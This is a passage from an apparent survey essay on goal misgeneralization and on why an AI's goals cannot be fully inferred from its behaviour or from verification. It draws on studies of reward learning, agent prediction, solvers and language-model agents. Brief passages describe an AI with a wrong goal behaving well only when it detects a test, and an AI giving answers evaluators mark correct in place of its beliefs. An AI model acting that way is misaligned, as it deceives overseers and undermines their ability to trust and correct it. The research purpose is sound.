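Skalse and colleagues also show how badly a reward learned in one environment can transfer to another. Suppose an action leads to a coin half the time and to a pit half the time. A reward function that gives 1 only for the coin and another that gives 1 only for the pit both assign that action an average reward of 0.5, so data that reveal only averages can't separate them. If the action always leads to the pit in the new environment, the first function gives it 0 and the second gives it 1.

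### Predicting what happens in new situations

An observer who is unsure of a policy's goal might still try to predict the policy's next actions from its past ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far this is possible in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an AI chooses the best action according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the AI's actions in training.

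In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure, and doctors later consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure good. This gives the following results, where the last column covers the patients who take the second drug:

| Treatment | Recover in training | Recover with good blood pressure, as a share of all patients | Possible recovery rate with the second drug |
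|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges are wide because the data don't show how the other 60% of patients would have responded if their blood pressure had been good. Anywhere from none to all of them could have recovered. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit the training data perfectly. In one, A cures 20% of the new patients and B cures 80%, while in the other, A cures 80% and B cures 40%. We can't tell from the AI's behaviour in training which model it has, so it could choose either A or B.

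More training environments narrow the ranges. If the AI knows that something has changed but not how, no choice can be ruled out. The same is true if it pursues a proxy with no known relation to the measured goal. Even if a patient who recovers has at least a 90% chance of counting as a success by the proxy, the ranges in this example are too wide to rule out either treatment.

This limit applies to an observer who sees only past behaviour. An engineer with a solver also has the network, and can find out what it does on inputs nobody has observed. If the new situation is in the input domain, the engineer doesn't need to infer the answer from the training data. The limit still applies when the engineer can't describe the new situation as a set of inputs, or when the policy keeps learning after the query.

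A proof also can't distinguish between goals that differ only outside its domain. For example, a query that covers only placements with one coin can't separate "reach the coin" from "reach the coin closest to the door". Similarly, both Aurora rules described earlier produced good training scores, and they could be distinguished only by testing inputs on which they differ.

### Whether complete behaviour is enough

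One may reply that safety depends on what a policy does, so an engineer who knows all of its behaviour does not need to know its goal. Skalse and colleagues make the related point that identifying a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the remaining candidates may lead to the same result in the intended use. Shah and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization in terms of behaviour.

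For a small policy in a closed domain, the reply seems right. Once someone has checked all 600 placements, it makes no practical difference whether the coin-seeker "wants" the coin or merely moves towards it. The engineer can also check each new input while the policy runs, and stop the policy if an input falls outside the domain.

The reply is weaker when the domain isn't closed. People attribute goals mainly to predict behaviour in situations they haven't checked, and a proof doesn't help there. A proof also applies only to the current weights. Two policies with identical behaviour may change differently when someone trains them further or edits their activations, and Brown and Young's results show that the effects of early training can persist through a later stage.

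### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have used a solver on a goal misgeneralization benchmark such as CoinRun or the cheese mazes. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues name safety, robustness and reachability as the properties that researchers verify. They compare solvers on tasks such as avoiding aircraft collisions, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They also note that queries about many steps have no standard benchmarks.

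The difficulty of the existing benchmarks probably explains much of this. CoinRun policies take images as input, so an engineer would have to describe every image with a coin in the wrong place. The maze network has 15 convolutional layers, and a useful query would let the walls, the mouse and the cheese all vary.

The grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are a better starting point. Each square of the 15 × 15 grid has a few yes-or-no inputs, such as whether it contains cheese, so an engineer can state exactly which mazes are goal-separating. With the walls fixed, running the policy on every combination of mouse and cheese positions would be enough. The engineer would need a solver to cover many wall layouts at once, and the convolutional networks the team used might still be too hard for it to analyze. A smaller network trained on the same task would be a reasonable first test.

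Such an experiment would show whether queries find wrong goals that random placements miss. In the published cases, someone who already suspected the proxy moved the coin or the cheese, and a few runs were enough to confirm it. The solver's advantage would be clearest for a policy that pursues the right goal almost everywhere and the wrong one in a small region.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose a series of actions, such as commands on a computer. Solvers can't handle models this large, and nobody can write constraints that cover every text in which helping the user and appearing to help the user require different actions. Researchers instead have to construct such situations one at a time and run the agent in them.

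In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could reach a goal square on a grid given as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

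This looks a little like the policy that collected too many keys, but the model may simply have misunderstood the grid. Its moves also became less accurate as grids grew larger and more crowded, which casts doubt on the premise that it is competent. Arghal and colleagues warn that a lack of ability can look like a lack of a goal. They add that language-model agents are unlikely to meet the assumptions under which experiments can identify a goal, including optimal behaviour and perfect generalization.

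They also point out that a system with the wrong goal might behave well because doing so serves that goal. A sampled test can miss this if the system can tell the test from real use. An UNSAT answer would not have this weakness if the query's domain included the inputs from real use, but no solver can provide one for such a system.

Some goals are hard to tell apart even with unlimited testing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that answers questions about facts its developers can't observe. The AI might report what it believes or give the answer its evaluators would mark as correct, and the two agree whenever the evaluators are right. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that uses only feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an AI that reports what it believes, even if all the feedback is correct.

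The theorem is about training, but testing has the same problem. A goal-separating question is one the evaluators would get wrong, and they can't recognize such a question if they can't observe the answer. Developers can construct some cases where they know a fact the evaluators don't, but good results in those cases may not generalize to facts nobody knows.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that on long tasks even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Some training methods score each step of a model's reasoning, but the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where people can check each step separately. The review finds no evidence that these methods detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long series of actions. Each step may look acceptable on its own, as with the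 grid policy that approaches the coin on every other move and never reaches it.
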